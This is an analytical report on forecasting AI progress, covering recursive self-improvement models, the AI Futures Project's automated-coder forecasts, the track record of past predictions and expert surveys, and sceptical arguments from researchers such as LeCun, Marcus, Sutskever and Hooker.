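In all these calculations, algorithmic progress is either steady or limited by compute. But if AI does part of the research, better AI produces better algorithms, which produce better AI. This feedback can strongly affect a forecast date, as the invented example shows if compute still grows fivefold a year but the pace of algorithmic progress doubles every year. Algorithms then improve threefold in the first year, 9-fold in the second, 81-fold in the third and about 6,600-fold in the fourth.

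| Effective compute required, relative to today | Steady algorithmic progress | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 1 million times | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 billion times | 7.7 years | 3.8 years |

With strong feedback, the range shrinks from five years to less than two, so the threshold matters much less. The date then depends mainly on whether such an acceleration happens and how long it lasts.

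Cunningham and colleagues examine both questions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

r × u × s > 1

The first, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The third, s, is the number of points a model gains on the ECI when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. It is about 6.5, which means about 15 points for every tenfold increase. The unknown is u, the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point. With the other two values, u has to exceed

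1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

so each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

To estimate the actual value of u, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start and a fourfold speed-up at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. A 9% speed-up per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, so u was about 9%, below the threshold. They think the staff probably overstated the speed-up, which would make u lower still.

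However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. Research effort may be more than tripling, though, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

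Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% the product is about 0.6. If all three numbers stayed constant and outside inputs kept growing, this feedback would eventually make algorithmic efficiency grow at least 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as with no feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier pace is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It adds that research can also become self-amplifying before anyone can see progress accelerate.

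An acceleration can also run out if AI can improve only part of the training process. If two necessary parts use equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute used by one would only double total efficiency. AI should first speed up work whose results software can check quickly, such as making code run faster. New network designs should benefit later because testing them takes expensive experiments. AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other valuable work, so an acceleration inside AI companies might not bring every capability threshold closer.

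### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, builds this feedback into its model. The model first predicts when an automated coder will arrive, which the group defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then simulates how automated research speeds up further progress.

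The first version used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. The group added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

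A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and leads to about May 2028. The table changes one value at a time, using alternatives that the group mentions.

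| Assumption | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median values | 21 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 |

In this model, the date depends more on the estimate of current uplift than on the threshold. Researchers can at least measure current uplift, though their measurements so far are poor. The value of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and 1.04 is the low end of a METR study whose participants probably gained less from AI than most engineers. Part of the evidence for the doubling time is a rise in reported uplift from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. But 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and 4 is an average from a different survey, so the change in method may explain some of the rise.

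If the rise was real, it also suggests feedback was stronger than the 9% average. ECI would normally gain about nine points in seven months, which implies about 14% per point, close to the 15% threshold. The true figure would be lower because Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was above the usual trend and because coding is only part of research.

All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the values for each method and all three methods feed into the same model of effective compute. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

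The forecasts moved earlier during 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the forecasters now expected this milestone in 2027.

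METR's study of Anthropic caused the latest change. Its central estimates imply that the company is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, a figure as uncertain as METR's estimates. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusion.

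Task horizons on real work at OpenAI have grown slowly, which suggests the opposite. Both findings may be right, since they concern different companies. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he used little Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published records as detailed as OpenAI's.

The August forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technology allows, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, so a forecast of what will happen should be later than these dates, by an amount the model doesn't estimate. If an automated coder doesn't arrive soon, the uncertainty grows quickly. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that later dates are more spread out partly because compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly in the model's later years.

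### Images, robots and physical work

None of these models has separate inputs and a separate threshold for multimodal or physical ability. The table shows what each model predicts a date for and which assumption most affects that date.

| Model | What it forecasts | Most influential assumption | Physical or multimodal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Which biological anchor applies | Not separate |
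| *Direct Approach* | Text that a judge can't tell from human writing | How good the judge is | Text only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Algorithmic progress depends on compute | Software tasks only |
| *GATE* | Share of tasks automated, and economic growth | Compute needed for full automation | Manual and cognitive tasks treated alike |
| *What will AI look like in 2030?* | Abilities in a given year | Benchmark gains carry over to real work | Separate trends for some sciences, none for robots |
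| Genewein and colleagues | Routes from AGI to superintelligence | Scaling can continue for long enough | Robotics left out |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder, then stronger AI | Current speed-up from AI, and feedback | Not modelled separately |

*GATE* comes closest to covering physical work because its economy includes all labour, but it models the automation of office tasks and plumbing jobs in the same way, using one measure of effective compute. Robots also need hardware and recordings of physical work, and factories have to build them in large numbers. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project use judgement to account for some of this. Lifland, for example, shortens his estimate of the time from an automated coder to stronger AI because he expects AI to automate chip design, chip production and eventually much of the economy.

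Leaving out the physical world may do little harm when forecasting planetary-scale abilities that consist of office work or finding flaws in software. A forecast for robots on building sites or farms needs its own threshold and growth rates, including one for the number of robots.

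## Past forecasts and expert judgement

The target dates of some AI predictions have now passed. The few predictions that AI would match or surpass people by the end of 2025 proved too early. Most of the others concern benchmark scores, revenue and other intermediate milestones, so a good record on them does not show that anyone can predict when AI will reach a capability threshold.

### A tournament from 2022

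In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were experts in those fields and superforecasters, who had unusually good records on earlier questions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

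| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes come from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. The participants overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

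The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This is only indirect evidence about AI, because the comparison pools all subjects. Simple rules do well when quantities change slowly or rare events don't happen, and many of the 38 questions fit one of these cases.

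### Benchmark scores a year ahead

Survey forecasts and trend extrapolations can be compared more directly on three benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had used release dates and Elo ratings to extrapolate scores on three of the same benchmarks to January 2026.

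| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Survey median | Trend forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | None | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | None | 40.7% |

The trend forecast was slightly closer on the first two benchmarks, and the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is not quite fair, because Pimpale and colleagues were predicting the score of an agent with simple tools. The result also covers only five of the seven tasks. Three benchmarks are too few to show which method is better, especially since many of the survey's respondents were extrapolating trends themselves.

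In the first two rows, both methods gave forecasts that were too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down the SWE-bench scores, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's later audit implies a rate of at least 16%, which makes faulty questions a more plausible explanation than they seemed at the time. On Cybench, some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny.

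Faulty test questions are common enough to affect forecasting records based on benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used benchmarks, ranging from 2% of the questions in one mathematics test to 42% in another.

Forecasts of time horizons are harder to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey began, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If the model's horizon was closer to four hours, as other accounts report, it had already passed all three medians.

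Extending the old seven-month doubling time from 1.5 hours gives 3.4 hours for the end of December. This matches the expert median, though the experts may not have calculated it that way. The 89-day doubling time measured since 2024 gives 11 hours.

Their longer-term forecast was even more cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Reaching it in 2030 would require a sharp slowdown, though some experts may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

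### Revenue, risk and public concern

Respondents to the 2025 survey were mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, and they expected rapid progress. But their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, just over half the actual $30.4 billion. One cause was an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Correcting that figure would still have left the forecast too low, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

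Respondents, by contrast, overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both rose from low to medium. They gave only a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expert training.

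Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* has a similar mix of errors. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and American chip restrictions on China in mid-2024, but both came earlier, in late 2022. The surge of AI-written propaganda he expected did not arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as remarkably accurate overall, but it was written by one of his later co-authors, who is not a neutral judge. People also tend to look up old forecasts after they have turned out well.

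Many bold predictions overestimated progress. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. It also records a 60% forecast that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2025, but none did.

Forecasts of social effects seem to fail more often than forecasts of test scores, partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer. Social effects also depend on the decisions of customers, governments and voters, which test scores don't measure.

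### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions that those about inputs, capabilities and effects can be checked separately. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline started close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing it. The scenario was therefore not a consensus forecast of the group.

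The AI Futures Project, which created the AI 2027 scenario, estimates in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% coding time horizon | 1.04 times the predicted pace on the intended curve, 0.66 times on the published one |
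| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| $500 billion valuation by June | Reached by October |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Behind |

The two time-horizon figures differ because the group drew its original curve incorrectly. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concern compute, which did well, so a plain average over predictions gives 75%. The group prefers to average over categories because it considers compute less informative about the pace of AI progress than direct signs of capability.

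Dividing the scenario's waiting times by 0.65 converts the grade into dates. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, after 33 months. Those waits become about 32 and 51 months, which gives late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the AI Futures Project moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

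The grade for research speed-up shows how easily such an assessment can change. It was low mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, after a randomised trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. By November 2026, the same forecasters had concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue has also moved further ahead since the grading, as one of the graders wrote in a comment on Second Thoughts.

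### What the record says about later dates

So far, forecasters' short-term accuracy has not shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

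Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmark scores mean for AGI, so another year of accurate score forecasts would not resolve it.

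Forecasting platforms' record differs somewhat from the tournament's. An Open Philanthropy analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, found no evidence that the forecasts had over- or underestimated progress overall. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts looking about two years ahead were less accurate than those looking less than a year ahead. Most AGI forecasts look much further ahead than two years.

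According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even for questions that require robotics. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the stricter "first general AI system". A moving date shows that forecasters have changed their minds, which is weaker evidence than a resolved question. The shifts across surveys, markets and models are also less independent than they look, because the people behind all three follow the same benchmarks and product releases.

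### Current dates and the questions behind them

In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The 2025 survey of 421 forecasters used a similar term, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and half of the forecasters expected such machines by 2030.

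In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists. The definition of AGI was demanding. A system has to be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

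| Group and date of survey | What they were dating | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| 421 survey respondents, for 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | By 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
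| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The 69-year gap between the first two rows is hard to defend as a considered view, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues add that different framings of the same definition can move the median by 10 to 15 years, as much as it shifted between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

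The panel's median of 2050 also makes AGI look nearer than the experts expected, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Under the same condition, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. An expert who held all these values would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057.

Survey results also depend on who answers. The survey behind the 2030 date recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter about AI, and three-quarters of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. But selection and wording don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

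The same panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would match a technology of the century, such as electricity, and another 35% that it would rank with agriculture or the rise of humans. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts can therefore expect worldwide effects well before their median date for AGI.

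### Whether text is enough

Forecasters who give dates in the 2030s or earlier usually assume that more compute, more data and better versions of today's methods will be enough. Several well-known researchers disagree, for different reasons.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of their actions. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2022, for example, he predicted that even a distant successor of GPT would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it, because he thought no text explained this. OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

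That result shows that text contains more physics than LeCun expected. It is weaker evidence about whether a model can act in a physical setting, where the evidence is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that Veo 3, Google DeepMind's video generator, could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. This supports LeCun's view that models can learn useful things from video, but also suggests that an existing kind of model can learn some of them when scaled up. Frontier models scored only 33% on a set of Earth observation questions, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

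LeCun's objection matters less for an automated coder, because it works entirely with text and software. Such a coder might be built even if he is right about human-level intelligence.

### Whether reliability will follow

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models rely on statistical patterns and fail unpredictably when a problem departs from those patterns. He thinks that scaling reduces these errors but does not make the systems dependable, and that developers will need to add explicit rules and symbols.

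Current models have weaknesses he could cite. The best one read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In a February 2026 test, 42 of 53 models answered "walk" when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, overlooking that the car has to be there. R&D World cites IBM's reply that the question is as much about ambiguous intent as about reasoning. Research tasks are a more serious weakness. On PaperArena, a test of working with scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%.

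However, the tasks at which models fail keep getting harder. Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and METR's 80% horizon has grown about as fast as its 50% horizon. But neither result shows that models are close to being reliable enough to work unsupervised, and Naam's data on real research tasks suggest they are not.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet that runs to the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus predicting that no single system would solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. One task is to turn proofs written for mathematicians into a form that software can verify. OpenAI's 2026 batch of manuscripts, many with formal proofs, suggests that models can now do much of this, at least for their own results. Another task is to write books good enough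 for a Pulitzer Prize. Success at that is far harder to check, and there is no comparable evidence that models can do it.

### Whether more compute still pays

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, believes that developers can no longer make progress mainly by scaling. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article written by Anthropic's model Claude, quotes him describing a move from an "age of scaling" to an "age of wonder and discovery". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he expects new research, rather than scale alone, to solve this problem.

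OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved from 2023 to 2025, which fits Sutskever's description, but it fell steeply in 2026. If he meant that pretraining had reached a lasting limit, the fall is evidence against his claim. OpenAI credits the fall to long-term research as well as compute, so the fall does not show that scale alone would have been enough.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led Cohere's research lab, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has weakened, because small models trained with newer methods keep overtaking larger, older ones. News Anyway gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outscored Falcon 180B a year later with about 1/22 of the parameters.

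Parameter counts exaggerate that difference. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model on about 15 trillion. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, Falcon used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 7.2 × 10^23, so the smaller model needed about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain in roughly a year is within the range of existing estimates of algorithmic progress, and better methods can improve large models too. A more striking case comes from genomics, where R&D World reports that GPN-Star, a model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one nearly 200 times larger.

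Hooker's examples are strong evidence against forecasting from raw compute alone. Forecasts based on effective compute already allow for gains from better methods, but they depend on those methods continuing to improve at a predictable rate.

Hooker also sat on the 12-person panel behind *AI Goes Mainstream*, the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. The panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel concludes developers are running short of new high-quality data and compute for frontier models is too expensive. The panel expects progress to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

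The warning about data agrees with Villalobos and colleagues, whose median date for using up public text was 2028. The point about cost depends on what investors will accept. The panel finds no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or company returns, and writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, but it could still fall short of what the chips and data centres cost. The largest companies were still raising their spending in 2026.

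Longer reasoning would still run into budget limits, and forecasts based on training compute would miss the progress it brings.

The panel's history is a reason to be cautious about its conclusion. In a talk on the report, described in Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), Wooldridge asks why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists among the panel's takeaways that few people predicted the present state of AI even five years ago, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues.
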